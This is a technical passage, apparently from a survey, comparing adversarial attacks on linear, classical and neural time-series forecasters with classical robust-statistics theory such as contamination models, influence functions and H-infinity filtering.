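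A linear forecast of $h$ future values from $L$ past values uses a matrix $H$ of weights, with one row for each future value. Anand and Pappas show that a perturbation whose squared changes add up to 1 can move the forecast by at most the largest singular value of $H$, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. Noise of the same average size typically moves the forecast less. When $h$ is no larger than $L$, the worst perturbation moves it between $\sqrt{L/h}$ and $\sqrt L$ times as far as typical noise does, which is between 2.6 and 9.2 times for a linear forecaster that predicts 12 hours from the past 84. The ratio is lowest when the forecast is equally sensitive in $h$ separate directions, because noise in any of them then does equal harm.

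### Two simple models

In simple exponential smoothing, the weights on a long record are $\alpha, \alpha(1-\alpha), \alpha(1-\alpha)^2$ and so on. They are all positive and add up to 1, so the worst shift is $e$ for every $\alpha$. The sum of their squares is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1-(1-\alpha)^2} = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha} .$$

In simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$, the squared weights sum to 1/9, so noise with a typical error of $e$ in each reading typically shifts the forecast by $e/3$. An attacker who can change each reading by up to $e$ can shift the forecast by at most $e$, three times as much.

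Lowering $\alpha$ averages the noise over more readings but leaves the worst shift at $e$. It reduces the worst shift only if the attacker is limited to changing recent readings. With $\alpha=0.2$, changing the latest reading moves the forecast by $0.2e$, while changing the latest ten moves it by $0.89e$.

The second model differences the series twice and has no other terms. It takes the change between the last two readings as the slope and extends it $h$ steps:

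$$\hat y_{t+h} = y_t + h(y_t-y_{t-1}) = (h+1)\,y_t - h\,y_{t-1} .$$

Consider a model that forecasts $h$ steps ahead by extending the line through the last two readings. Changing each reading by at most $e$ can shift the forecast by up to $(2h+1)e$, while independent noise with standard deviation $e$ in each reading gives the forecast a standard deviation of $e\sqrt{(h+1)^2+h^2}$. At $h=10$, the worst shift is $21e$ and the standard deviation is about $14.9e$. For example, the workshop's last two true readings are 99 and 100, so the model forecasts 110 for day 20. If someone lowers the first reading by 2 and raises the second by 2, the slope becomes 5 and the forecast becomes 152.

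| Forecaster | Worst shift | Standard deviation under noise | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | $e$ | $e$ | 1 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha=0.8$ | $e$ | $0.82e$ | 1.2 |
| Exponential smoothing, $\alpha=0.2$ | $e$ | $0.33e$ | 3 |
| Mean of the latest 128 readings | $e$ | $0.09e$ | 11.3 |
| Twice-differenced, $h=1$ | $3e$ | $2.2e$ | 1.3 |
| Twice-differenced, $h=10$ | $21e$ | $14.9e$ | 1.4 |

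The attacker's advantage over noise is greatest against the 128-reading mean, but only because noise barely affects that model. The twice-differenced model is fragile even without an attacker, since normally distributed noise of standard deviation $e$ moves its ten-step forecast by more than $21e$ about one time in six. A simple model can therefore be very easy to attack, but its owner would probably notice the problem in ordinary use. If a model averages away noise, ordinary use would not reveal that it is vulnerable to attack.

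The weights in every row of the table add up to 1, as they must for any linear forecaster that follows a change of level, so that raising every reading by 5 raises the forecast by 5. Their absolute values therefore add up to at least 1, and the worst shift is at least $e$. Exponential smoothing achieves this minimum. The twice-differenced model's worst shift is far larger because its two large weights, 11 and −10, have opposite signs. Their effects nearly cancel when neighbouring readings have similar errors, but add up when an attacker moves the readings in opposite directions.

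The size of the gap also depends on whether the errors are independent across readings. If a badly calibrated meter adds the same error to every reading, the forecast from any model in the table shifts by that error. For exponential smoothing, this is the worst possible perturbation within the budget, so a common fault can do as much harm as an attacker could, and the attacker's threefold advantage at $\alpha=0.2$ disappears. For the twice-differenced model at $h=10$, the same fault does only one twenty-first of the worst possible harm.

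The effect of a longer horizon depends on how the model carries an error forward. In a first-order autoregression, the $h$-step forecast gives the latest reading a weight of $\phi^h$, which shrinks as $h$ grows if $\phi$ is between −1 and 1. In the twice-differenced model, the worst shift grows linearly with $h$. Anand and Pappas show that the shift can grow exponentially with the horizon if the part of the forecaster that feeds its own predictions back in is unstable, meaning that it amplifies its state at each step. An unstable encoder, the part that reads the window, can cause similar growth as the window gets longer. In their test of a linear predictor on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack increased steadily with both the window and the horizon.

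### From weights to gradients

A neural forecaster has no fixed weights, but for small changes its gradient has the same role:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} .$$

Replacing $w_i$ with $g_i$ in the two formulas approximates the worst shift and the effect of noise. Unlike $w_i$, $g_i$ depends on the input window, so a network's stability can vary from one window to another. Training on clean data also does not directly limit the sum of the absolute gradients. Large gradients of opposite sign can cancel on normal windows, as the weights of 11 and −10 do, without reducing accuracy on clean data.

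The advantage for a real network is probably below the limit of $\sqrt L$, because Zhang and colleagues found that the steepest gradients were concentrated near the end of the window. If 25 of 128 readings shared the whole gradient equally, the advantage would be 5 instead of 11.3. They also found that the error under attack rose more than sevenfold when the window grew from 128 readings to 512, which only doubles $\sqrt L$. The larger rise suggests that the models also became more sensitive overall, although effects that the linear approximation leaves out may have contributed.

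Anand and Pappas use near-linearity to attack a neural forecaster without its gradient. If a forecaster is roughly linear, multiplying the whole window by 1.1 multiplies the forecast by about 1.1. The attacker can then calculate from data alone how far to scale the window without setting off an alarm based on the size of the forecast error. On road-traffic data, the model's average absolute error was 0.012 without an attack, 0.069 under PGD and 0.261 under this scaling attack. On daily births in the United States, PGD left the error almost unchanged at about 379, while scaling raised it to 922. The calculation requires the true future values, which the attacker knew in these tests.

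Su and colleagues provide indirect evidence that other networks are close to linear when each reading changes by at most 10%. A single gradient step raised squared error, averaged over their four forecasters, by 6.1% on electricity-transformer data, 8.0% on electricity consumption and 3.1% on traffic. Ten smaller steps, with the gradient recomputed each time, raised it by 6.3%, 7.5% and 3.1%. If the gradient had changed much within that range, the ten steps should have raised the error clearly more than the single step did. However, both attacks had to choose at random among conflicting values for the same moment, which may have hidden a difference.

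The approximation fails when a perturbation is large enough to change the gradient. Suppose that part of a network adds 5 units to the forecast for every unit by which the latest reading exceeds 105. At a reading of 103, this part has a gradient of zero and an increase of 1 has no effect, but an increase of 4 adds 10 to the forecast. The formulas are also not useful for forecasters that sort values into bins, because a tiny change usually does nothing while a slightly larger one can move a value into the next bin. In both cases, a forecaster can have a small gradient without being robust.

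Where the approximation holds, a noise test gives a rough bound on the damage from an attack. If adding noise of standard deviation $e$ to the window many times produces forecasts with standard deviation $s$, then the worst shift from changing each reading by up to $e$ is between $s$ and $s\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of readings in the window. For 128 readings, the upper bound is about eleven times the lower one, but the test doesn't require access to the model's parameters.

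### How closely the two kinds of robustness are linked

Most of the theory linking noise to adversarial perturbations concerns image classifiers. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, and a boundary separates the inputs assigned to one class from those assigned to another. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compare the length of the shortest perturbation that crosses this boundary with the length needed in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the random perturbation has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long.

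They also study an attacker with partial control, who can only combine $m$ random patterns, in any proportions. This attacker needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as large as the shortest one. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the factor is only 10, so an attacker who controls a small share of the input can still do a lot of harm. In tests of four image-recognition networks, with $m$ as low as 1% of $d$, the average perturbation was within 10% of this prediction. By the same calculation for a linear forecaster, this attacker has about $\sqrt m$ times the effect of random noise with the same average squared size. With 128 readings, that is about 2.8 times for eight patterns and 11.3 times for complete control.

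Networks follow the linear rule only if their boundaries are nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues prove the result when the boundary's curvature times its distance is below roughly $0.2m/d$. The condition is strictest for pure noise, which must move the input furthest to reach the boundary, so curvature can affect it most.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, go further and argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon. For a linear classifier, they relate the error rate $\mu$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the distance $D$ from the clean image to the nearest error:

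$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If 1% of images with noise of standard deviation 0.1 are misclassified, the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far. A classifier that makes even occasional mistakes in noise must therefore have errors very close to the clean image.

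The image networks that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this linear prediction. Training on noisy images improved robustness to both noise and adversarial perturbations, and so did training on adversarial examples. Several published defences had only made gradients hard to follow, without removing the errors, and these also failed to improve accuracy on noisy images. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing claimed defences on noise.

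The link is not perfect even for images. Ford and colleagues describe a network for handwritten digits that adversarial training had made robust to small perturbations but no better at handling noise. Adversarial training also reduced another network's accuracy on images with very low contrast from about 86% to 55%. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarial errors on a controlled visual task. Ordinary errors lay near the true boundary between classes, in cases that people also find hard, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Despite this difference, training with Gaussian noise removed about 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of those that remained were near the true boundary.

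### What carries over to forecasting

A forecast has no boundary between right and wrong answers unless its user sets a threshold. Suppose a grid operator has to buy emergency power whenever the forecast rises by more than some amount $\tau$. If the forecaster is linear, Ford and colleagues' formula then applies exactly. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit causes such a rise 1% of the time, an attacker can cause one with changes whose squares add up to $2.33^2$. Over 128 readings, that is a root-mean-square change of about 0.21 units per reading, or about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

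A weaker result holds for any forecaster, linear or not. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about the normal distribution that applies to any set of inputs, including the windows that push a forecast past a threshold. If adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a given window pushes the forecast past the threshold at least 1% of the time, then at least half of the noisy windows are within $2.33\sigma$ of a window that does so. This bound applies to the noisy windows and may not hold for the clean window at their centre.

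If noise often causes large shifts in a forecast, an attacker can cause them with small changes, but a forecast that performs well in noise may still be vulnerable to attack. For example, noise shifts the forecast by $e/3$ both for exponential smoothing at $\alpha=0.2$ and for a first-order autoregression with a known mean and $\phi=1/3$, so a noise test cannot distinguish them. An attacker can shift the smoothing forecast by up to $e$, but the autoregression's by only $e/3$, because the autoregression puts all its weight on one reading. Ranking forecasters by their performance in noise can therefore give the wrong order for their performance under attack.

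Another difference is that Ford and colleagues assume a noisy image still belongs to its original class, so an ideal classifier would give it the same label. In forecasting, a higher electricity reading may be a real rise in demand, and then the forecast should usually rise too.

For this reason, definitions of robustness for forecasts usually limit how far the output moves instead of requiring it to stay the same. Yoon and colleagues call a probabilistic forecaster $\varepsilon$–$\eta$ robust at a window if any perturbation smaller than $\eta$ moves the predicted distribution for each future date by less than $\varepsilon$. They measure this movement with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a linear forecaster that outputs a single number, this distance is the size of the shift in the forecast, and the formulas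 above give the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ for each $\eta$.

### Few direct comparisons of classical and neural forecasters

Hardly any experiments compare attacks on classical and neural forecasters under equal budgets. Zhang and colleagues tested only foundation models, and Su and colleagues tested four neural networks. *Detect, Repair and Audit* mentions ARIMA and exponential smoothing as earlier methods but studies only TimeGPT, TimesFM and TimeLLM, which adapts a language model to time series.

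*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) compares a wider range of models: a linear forecaster, four kinds of neural network, the foundation model Chronos-2 and a seasonal naive method that repeats the latest season. The faults include Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 and single spikes of up to 7.5 standard deviations. Nobody chooses these faults to harm a particular forecaster, so they test the effect of random errors, not the effect of the worst shift. The two effects are nearly the same for the seasonal naive method, since each forecast value copies one reading, but for a network the worst shift may do much more harm.

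Even among neural networks, which model is best can depend on the perturbation budget. The table shows mean squared errors for electricity consumption forecasts before and after Su and colleagues' strongest attack, which assigned only one false value to each time step.

| Forecaster | Type of network | Clean data | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | Transformer | 0.154 | 0.240 |
| FreTS | Multilayer perceptron | 0.195 | 0.225 |
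| SegRNN | Recurrent | 0.206 | 0.237 |
| TimesNet | Convolutional | 0.259 | 0.322 |

The most accurate model on clean data fell to third place under attack. On the traffic data, the same model ranked first both before and after the attack, so the drop in rank depends on the data as well as the model's design.

For classical models with fixed parameters, the formulas can partly replace the missing experiments. If every reading is positive and may change by up to 10%, an attacker can move a simple exponential smoothing forecast by at most 10%. If every reading may instead change by up to one standard deviation of the series, the forecast moves by at most one standard deviation.

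The percentage increase in error depends heavily on how accurate the forecast was before the attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PGD increased TimesFM's error by an average of 33 times its clean value. With changes of up to one standard deviation per reading, exponential smoothing could match that increase only if its clean error were below about 3% of a standard deviation. The same changes can move the twice-differenced model's forecast ten steps ahead by 21 standard deviations, so that model could match the increase with a clean error of 64% of a standard deviation.

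## Does robust statistics not already assume an adversary?

A statistician could object to the comparison between outliers and attacks, because robust statistics has assumed an adversary since the 1960s. The breakdown point, for example, involves no probabilities and allows for the worst possible bad values. Ma and Genton's version for time series also allows for the worst positions. An estimate that tolerates 25% bad readings does so whether they come from a broken meter or from someone who has studied the estimator.

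Peter Huber's theory of 1964 is explicitly a game, which Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, sets out step by step. The statistician picks a function $\psi$ that limits the influence of each reading. An imaginary opponent, nature, picks a distribution $F$ in which a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the readings are normal and the rest follow any symmetric distribution. The statistician wants the estimate to have a small variance $V$, and nature wants it to have a large one. Huber found a pair of choices, $\psi_0$ and $F_0$, that neither side can improve on alone:

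$$\max_F V(\psi_0,F) = V(\psi_0,F_0) = \min_\psi V(\psi,F_0).$$

The winning $\psi_0$ is the Huber function, which Gelper and colleagues use to clean readings. The best cutoff $k$ solves

$$\frac{2q(k)}{k} - 2\Phi(-k) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $q$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the cutoff is about 1.40 standard deviations, and nature can raise the variance to at most 1.26 times that of the mean on clean data. If the statistician uses the mean, nature can raise the variance without limit.

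### What the opponent knows

In later models, the opponent can see the data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines three models of contamination. In all three, the opponent may know the estimator and the clean distribution, much as a white-box attacker knows the forecaster.

| Model | What the opponent chooses | Sees the clean readings first? | Largest shift of the median, 10% bad readings |
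|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | The distribution of the bad readings, which fall at random positions | No | 0.14 |
| Oblivious | The positions and values of the bad readings | No | 0.14 |
| Strong | The positions and values of the bad readings | Yes | 0.25 |

The last column applies to a long record of independent standard normal readings. In the Huber and oblivious models, the bad readings replace good ones equally from both sides of the centre. If the bad readings are all very high, the median moves to the point $m$ where $0.9\,\Phi(m)=0.5$, which is 0.14. In the strong model, the opponent can take a tenth of all the readings from the lower side and make them high. The median then moves to the point where $\Phi(m)=0.6$, which is 0.25.

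According to Loh, no estimate that shifts with the data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median in Huber's model. Kamath (2025), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives a similar result for strong contamination. If an opponent replaces a fraction $\eta < 1/3$ of $n$ normally distributed readings, the median's error is very likely to be at most a constant times $(1/\sqrt n + \eta)$. Other estimates can improve only the constant.

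Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that any method that works against an opponent who cannot see the data can be made to work against one who can. The statistician collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. This can require far more data, since the sample size in their proof grows with the fourth power of the original size.

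Canonne and colleagues study the task of deciding whether a normal distribution in many dimensions has a mean of zero or a mean at least a given distance from zero. When the number of dimensions is very large, the required sample size is larger by a factor of roughly $1/\varepsilon$ if the opponent can see the data, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of the sample that is bad. If 5% is bad, the factor is about 20. Seeing the data makes no such difference when the task is to estimate the mean.

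Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study tests that decide which of two known distributions produced the data. They show that seeing the data helps the opponent no more than a slight increase in $\varepsilon$, the fraction the opponent controls, would. They also show that a test tuned to one value of $\varepsilon$ can fail completely when the true value is only slightly higher, so a guarantee of this kind depends on a good estimate of $\varepsilon$.

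These three studies assume independent observations, whose order does not matter. In a time series, an opponent can do a lot of harm without seeing any data by corrupting the last reading before the forecast. Huber's model corrupts readings at random positions, so it rarely corrupts that one. Blanc and Valiant's remedy does not carry over directly to time series, because randomly selecting readings loses the order that a forecaster relies on.

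### Poisoned training data

The strong contamination model covers data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, provided that only a minority of the data is corrupt. Kamath mentions poisoning as a reason to study such adversaries, as do Canonne and colleagues.

Genton's breakdown calculation for the AR(1) also shows how to poison a classical forecaster. Someone who can overwrite five consecutive readings in a long history can set the estimated coefficient close to 0.8. A robust estimate that tolerates 25% bad readings prevents this.

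The assumption that only a minority of readings are wrong is harder to justify for attacks than for accidents. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports on engineering, medical and seismological data and concluded that 5–10% wrong values were typical. Figures like these come from blunders and faults, so they are of little use for predicting how many readings an attacker will change, since someone who controls the meter can change as many as they like.

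Neural forecasters make the minority condition harder to meet. In the format that Su and colleagues use, each training example spans 192 consecutive readings, 96 as inputs and 96 as targets. Changing every 192nd reading, about 0.5% of the history, therefore puts a bad value in every example, and changing every 384th puts one in half of them. One bad value among 192 may do little harm, but a guarantee that requires most examples to be clean no longer applies.

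There is little direct evidence on how poisoning affects neural forecasters. Miermont and colleagues retrained their forecasters on corrupted data, but they designed the corruptions to harm forecasts at test time, not to spoil the training, so their result does not show what a dedicated poisoning attack could do.

### Correcting the data or preparing for worse

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, argue that the order of events separates two kinds of robustness. In robust statistics, the contamination happens before the statistician makes a decision, such as choosing a parameter, so the statistician can try to undo it. In distributionally robust optimisation, the data change after the decision, so the statistician has to prepare for the worst. Write $\ell(\theta,y)$ for the loss from using parameter $\theta$ when the reading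 is $y$. The two approaches then solve

$$\min_\theta \min_{Q\in\mathcal R} \mathbb E_Q\,\ell(\theta,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta \max_{Q\in\mathcal B} \mathbb E_Q\,\ell(\theta,y).$$

The set $\mathcal R$ contains the clean distributions that might underlie the contaminated data, and $\mathcal B$ contains the distributions that future data might have. Robust statistics is optimistic in the sense that it looks for the clean distribution that fits best.

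The two approaches can move an estimate in opposite directions. Take the workshop's ten readings, with 161 recorded on day 8 and a mean of 106.3. Use squared error, and let both sets consist of the ten records that result from deleting one reading. The optimistic rule deletes 161 and estimates 100.2. The pessimistic rule, which is designed for a future in which days like day 8 are more common, estimates 106.7.

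A test-time attack alters a forecaster's input window after the model's parameters are fixed but before it makes its forecast. Robust estimation of the parameters comes too early to correct the attack, but a robust filter can still act on it because it works on the window itself. Robust statistics therefore also applies to test-time data in exponential smoothing, where the level is both an estimate and the forecast. The timing problem is most serious for networks, whose parameters are fixed long before the window arrives.

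### Parameter error and forecast error

Robust statisticians judge an estimate by how well it describes the clean process. In Blanchet and colleagues' formulation, the statistician fits parameters to contaminated data and then measures the fitted parameters' loss on clean data. An attacker who changes the input window cares instead about the forecast.

In an AR(1) with mean zero, a coefficient of 0.5 and shocks of standard deviation 1, the readings have a standard deviation of 1.15. An error in the coefficient changes the forecast by that error times the latest reading. In Muler and colleagues' test with outliers of size 6, the typical error of maximum likelihood is 0.43, which changes the forecast by about 0.5 when the latest reading is one standard deviation from zero. The typical error of their robust estimate is 0.07, which changes the same forecast by only 0.08. But an attacker who raises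 the latest reading by 1 still changes the forecast by 0.5, even if the coefficient is exactly right.

### Small changes to every reading

Contamination models limit how many readings are bad, whereas most attack budgets limit the size of the changes. If every reading changes, even by a tiny amount, the contaminated fraction is 100%. That is above any breakdown point, so the guarantee no longer applies. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, call it a potential weakness of the classical model that most of the data must stay exactly the same.

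Robust exponential smoothing does not protect the forecast when someone raises all ten of the workshop's readings by 2. With a starting scale of 2, every altered reading stays inside the cleaning rule's band, so the forecast rises by almost exactly 2, as it does without cleaning.

An estimate can still behave well when its guarantee no longer applies, though. The median's breakdown point is 50%, so it gives no useful limit when all of the same ten readings change. Even so, the median rises only from 100 to 102, as much as the readings themselves.

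Bayraktar and Lai (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, argue that an adversary who can change every reading is more powerful than a classical contaminator, because the adversary could replace the data with a sample from any contaminated distribution. This holds only if the adversary's budget is large enough. With a smaller budget, neither opponent can do everything the other can. For example, if the average squared change in ten readings may not exceed 4, the adversary cannot move any single reading by more than about 6.3, and so cannot reproduce the clerk's error of 60.

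### The adversarial influence function

Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, adapt the influence function to an attacker who sees all the data and may change every reading. For an estimate $T$ from $N$ readings, the largest possible shift is

$$\Delta T(\eta) = \max_\delta\left\{\,|T(x+\delta)-T(x)| \;:\; \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N|\delta_n|^p \le \eta^p\right\}.$$

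The adversarial influence function is the size of this shift per unit of budget when the budget is very small:

$$\mathrm{AIF}(T,x,p) = \lim_{\eta\downarrow 0}\frac{\Delta T(\eta)}{\eta}.$$

Setting $p=2$ limits the root-mean-square change, and $p=1$ limits the average absolute change. As $p$ approaches zero, the constraint instead limits the number of changed readings, so Lai and Bayraktar treat classical contamination as a special case.

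They calculate the function for M-estimates of location, which estimate the centre of the data by solving $\sum_n\psi(x_n-T)=0$. A small change in reading $n$ moves such an estimate by $w_n$ times the change, where

$$w_n = \frac{\psi'(x_n-T)}{\sum_j \psi'(x_j-T)} .$$

The estimate therefore behaves like a weighted sum whose weights add to 1. With $p=2$, the adversarial influence function is $\sqrt{N\sum_n w_n^2}$, the same expression that gives the worst shift of a linear forecast. Its minimum is 1, which it reaches when all the weights are equal and the estimate is the mean. Lai and Bayraktar show that the mean is also best for every other $p \ge 1$.

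The Huber estimate gives no weight to readings beyond its cutoff and equal weight to the rest. If a fraction $\beta$ of the readings lie within the cutoff, the estimate's adversarial influence function is $\sqrt{1/\beta}$ for $p=2$, which is larger than the mean's. The table gives values for long records of standard normal data. A 10% trimmed mean drops the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of the readings and averages the others.

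| Estimate | Gross-error sensitivity (outliers) | AIF, root-mean-square change | AIF, average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | infinite | 1 | 1 |
| Huber, cutoff 2 | 2.10 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Huber, cutoff 1 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.60 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 25% trimmed mean | 1.35 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Median | 1.25 | infinite | infinite |

The mean is the worst estimate against outliers and the best against this attacker, and the median is the reverse. Trimming 10% of the data from each end before averaging is a compromise that limits the influence of outliers and makes the attacker's effect only 12% larger than with the mean. Lai and Bayraktar also derive the estimate with the smallest adversarial influence function for a given limit on gross-error sensitivity. It reduces the influence of the tails, as classical robust estimates do, but with different thresholds. Bayraktar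 and Lai extend the measure to regression and find a similar tradeoff when estimating the centre and the spread together.

### The mean and the median under attack

Suppose a forecaster predicts the next value as the mean or median of many standard normal readings, and an attacker may change the readings by a root-mean-square amount of up to 0.1. The average change cannot exceed the root-mean-square change, so the mean moves by at most 0.1. The attacker can reach this limit by raising every reading by 0.1.

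The attacker can move the median further by concentrating on the readings that matter. To raise it from 0 to $m$, it is enough to lift the readings between 0 and $m$ up to $m$ and leave the others alone. The average squared change is then

$$\int_0^m (m-x)^2 q(x)\,dx \approx \frac{q(0)\,m^3}{3}, \qquad q(0)\approx 0.399 .$$

Setting this equal to $0.1^2$ gives $m\approx0.42$, so the median moves about four times as far as the mean. With a budget of 0.01, the median moves by 0.09, or nine times as far as the mean. The ratio grows without limit as the budget shrinks, which is why the median's adversarial influence function is infinite.

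The attack on the median with a budget of 0.1 changes only about 16% of the readings. The strong contamination model gives the same limit of 0.42 for an opponent who changes 16% of the readings by any amount. A statistician who knew that fraction could use classical theory to predict the damage correctly. But the fraction can't be worked out from the size budget alone, because the same budget also allows the attacker to change all the readings.

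If the attacker may instead change each reading by at most 0.1, which is the most common kind of limit on attacks, they can move either the mean or the median forecast by up to 0.1. Neither forecast falls when a reading rises, and both rise by 0.1 when every reading does. The attacked readings lie between the true readings lowered by 0.1 and the true readings raised by 0.1, so the attacked forecast lies within 0.1 of the original. The same argument applies to robust exponential smoothing if its scale stays fixed. Robustness to outliers therefore does not make a forecast more vulnerable under this limit.

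The mean's advantage under an average-size budget also depends on the series being steady. When the level drifts, a forecaster has to give recent readings more weight, and unequal weights help the attacker. For exponential smoothing with $\alpha=0.2$ and 128 readings, $\sqrt{N\sum w_n^2}$ is about 3.8, compared with 1 for the mean.

### Small errors in classical robust statistics

Robust statisticians have considered small errors in all the data since the field's early years. Hampel gives three main reasons why data depart from a model: gross errors, the approximate nature of the model, and "local inaccuracies" such as rounding and grouping. Hampel regards local inaccuracies as usually the least harmful of the three, though slightly inconvenient for estimates like the median.

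The classical measure of their effect is the local-shift sensitivity, the steepest slope of the influence function:

$$\lambda^* = \sup_{x\ne y}\frac{|\mathrm{IF}(y)-\mathrm{IF}(x)|}{|y-x|} .$$

Local-shift sensitivity measures how an estimate responds when a few readings move from $x$ to a nearby value $y$. The mean's influence function is a straight line with slope 1, so its local-shift sensitivity is 1. The median's influence function jumps at the centre, so its sensitivity is infinite. For the estimates in the table, local-shift sensitivity equals the adversarial influence function for average absolute change. Robust statisticians therefore had a measure of this weakness in the median decades before anyone studied how the median responds to attacks.

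Hampel's notion of qualitative robustness is broader. It requires that a small change in the distribution of the data cause only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. The usual measure of change is the Prohorov distance. According to *De-meaning Simulation Studies* (2026), two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are within $\epsilon$ of each other if every open set $A$ satisfies

$$P(A) < Q(A^\epsilon)+\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad Q(A) < P(A^\epsilon)+\epsilon,$$

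where $A^\epsilon$ contains all the points within $\epsilon$ of $A$. Roughly, a fraction $\epsilon$ of the readings may move anywhere, and all the others may move by up to $\epsilon$. This definition covers a few outliers and small changes to everything else at the same time. The median is continuous with respect to this distance and the mean is not, because a tiny fraction of extreme readings can move the mean by any amount.

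Continuity does not limit how quickly damage grows with the budget. *Distributional stability of sparse inverse covariance matrix estimators* (2024) contrasts qualitative robustness with the stability that researchers in optimisation usually require, where the effect is at most a fixed multiple of the change. For example, the attack on the median can shift it by at most about $1.96\,\eta^{2/3}$ for a small root-mean-square budget $\eta$. This shift shrinks to zero with the budget, but it exceeds any fixed multiple of $\eta$ once $\eta$ is small enough.

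*Qualitative robustness of statistical functionals under strong mixing* (2012) extends Hampel's idea to time series in which the dependence between readings fades as they get further apart. The result applies to large samples, so it does not cover forecasts made from a short window.

Wasserstein contamination limits the average distance that the data can move. Blanchet and colleagues describe it as a model for rounding errors and for slight changes to every observation. *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2024) combines it with outliers, letting an adversary replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with anything and move the rest by an average distance of up to $\rho$.

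Pittas and Pensia point out that the mean is good enough against the small changes alone. When both kinds of corruption are present, the best possible error is, up to a constant factor, the error due to outliers plus $\rho$, and a trimmed mean achieves it. Trimming is too slow to compute for data with many dimensions, but Pittas and Pensia prove that a family of fast algorithms designed only for outliers also reaches this error after a change to one setting.

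Suppose that 5% of the readings in a long standard normal record become enormous and all the others rise by 0.1. The mean rises without limit, but the median rises by only 0.17 and the 10% trimmed mean by 0.19. Robust estimates of the centre of the data can therefore handle outliers and small changes together.

### Worst-case regression and filtering

Two methods from optimisation and control theory deal with chosen changes to all the data in models closer to those used for forecasting. Robust least squares chooses regression coefficients $\beta$ for the worst change to the data. Let $X$ hold the inputs and $y$ the targets, and let the squared changes to all their entries add up to at most $\rho^2$. The worst change $\Delta$ makes the residuals longer by $\rho\sqrt{1+\|\beta\|^2}$, so the problem becomes

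$$\min_\beta\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\big\|(y+\Delta_y)-(X+\Delta_X)\beta\big\| \;=\; \min_\beta\Big(\|y-X\beta\|+\rho\sqrt{1+\|\beta\|^2}\Big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of a sum of squares. The extra term penalises large coefficients. In an autoregression, the coefficients are also the weights on the window, so the penalty reduces sensitivity at test time too. The twice-differenced model's ten-step weights of 11 and −10 have a penalty of $14.9\rho$, compared with $1.4\rho$ for a forecast that repeats the latest reading. Blanchet and colleagues explain that ridge regression and the lasso, two standard methods that penalise large coefficients, are also robust to changes in the distribution of the data in a precise sense.

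*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2019) proves guarantees for both training data and new data in principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few. The adversary may move every training point by a limited amount, and the method also limits how far a small change to a new point can move its compressed version.

H-infinity filtering is a worst-case counterpart of the Kalman filter. The Kalman filter minimises the average squared error for random noise with known variances. An H-infinity filter instead guarantees that

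$$\sum_t(\text{estimation error at time } t)^2 \;\le\; \gamma^2 \times (\text{total squared disturbance})$$

for every possible sequence of disturbances, including one that an attacker has chosen. The disturbances include errors in the readings, shocks to the true series and an error in the starting value. The designer looks for a filter with a small $\gamma$.

A similar bound applies directly to the forecasts of simple linear models. If someone changes the readings in a record, the total squared change in the exponential smoothing forecasts is no more than the total squared change in the readings, for any $\alpha$. For the autoregression with weights of 0.5 and −0.6, the limit is $1.1^2=1.21$ times the total squared change in the readings. For the twice-differenced model ten steps ahead, it is $21^2=441$ times. These bounds apply to whole records, so they already account for each moment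 having only one value.

The error that an H-infinity bound allows grows with the disturbance, so the bound offers little protection against outliers. Exponential smoothing satisfies the bound above with a factor of 1, but with $\alpha=0.5$ an error of 60 in the newest reading moves the forecast by 30. Blanchet and colleagues describe another approach, in which the Kalman filter guards against every noise distribution close to an assumed one. If closeness is measured by the average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, the filter changes. If it is measured by likelihood ratios, the filter often stays the same and only its expected error rises.

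### How much of the claim survives

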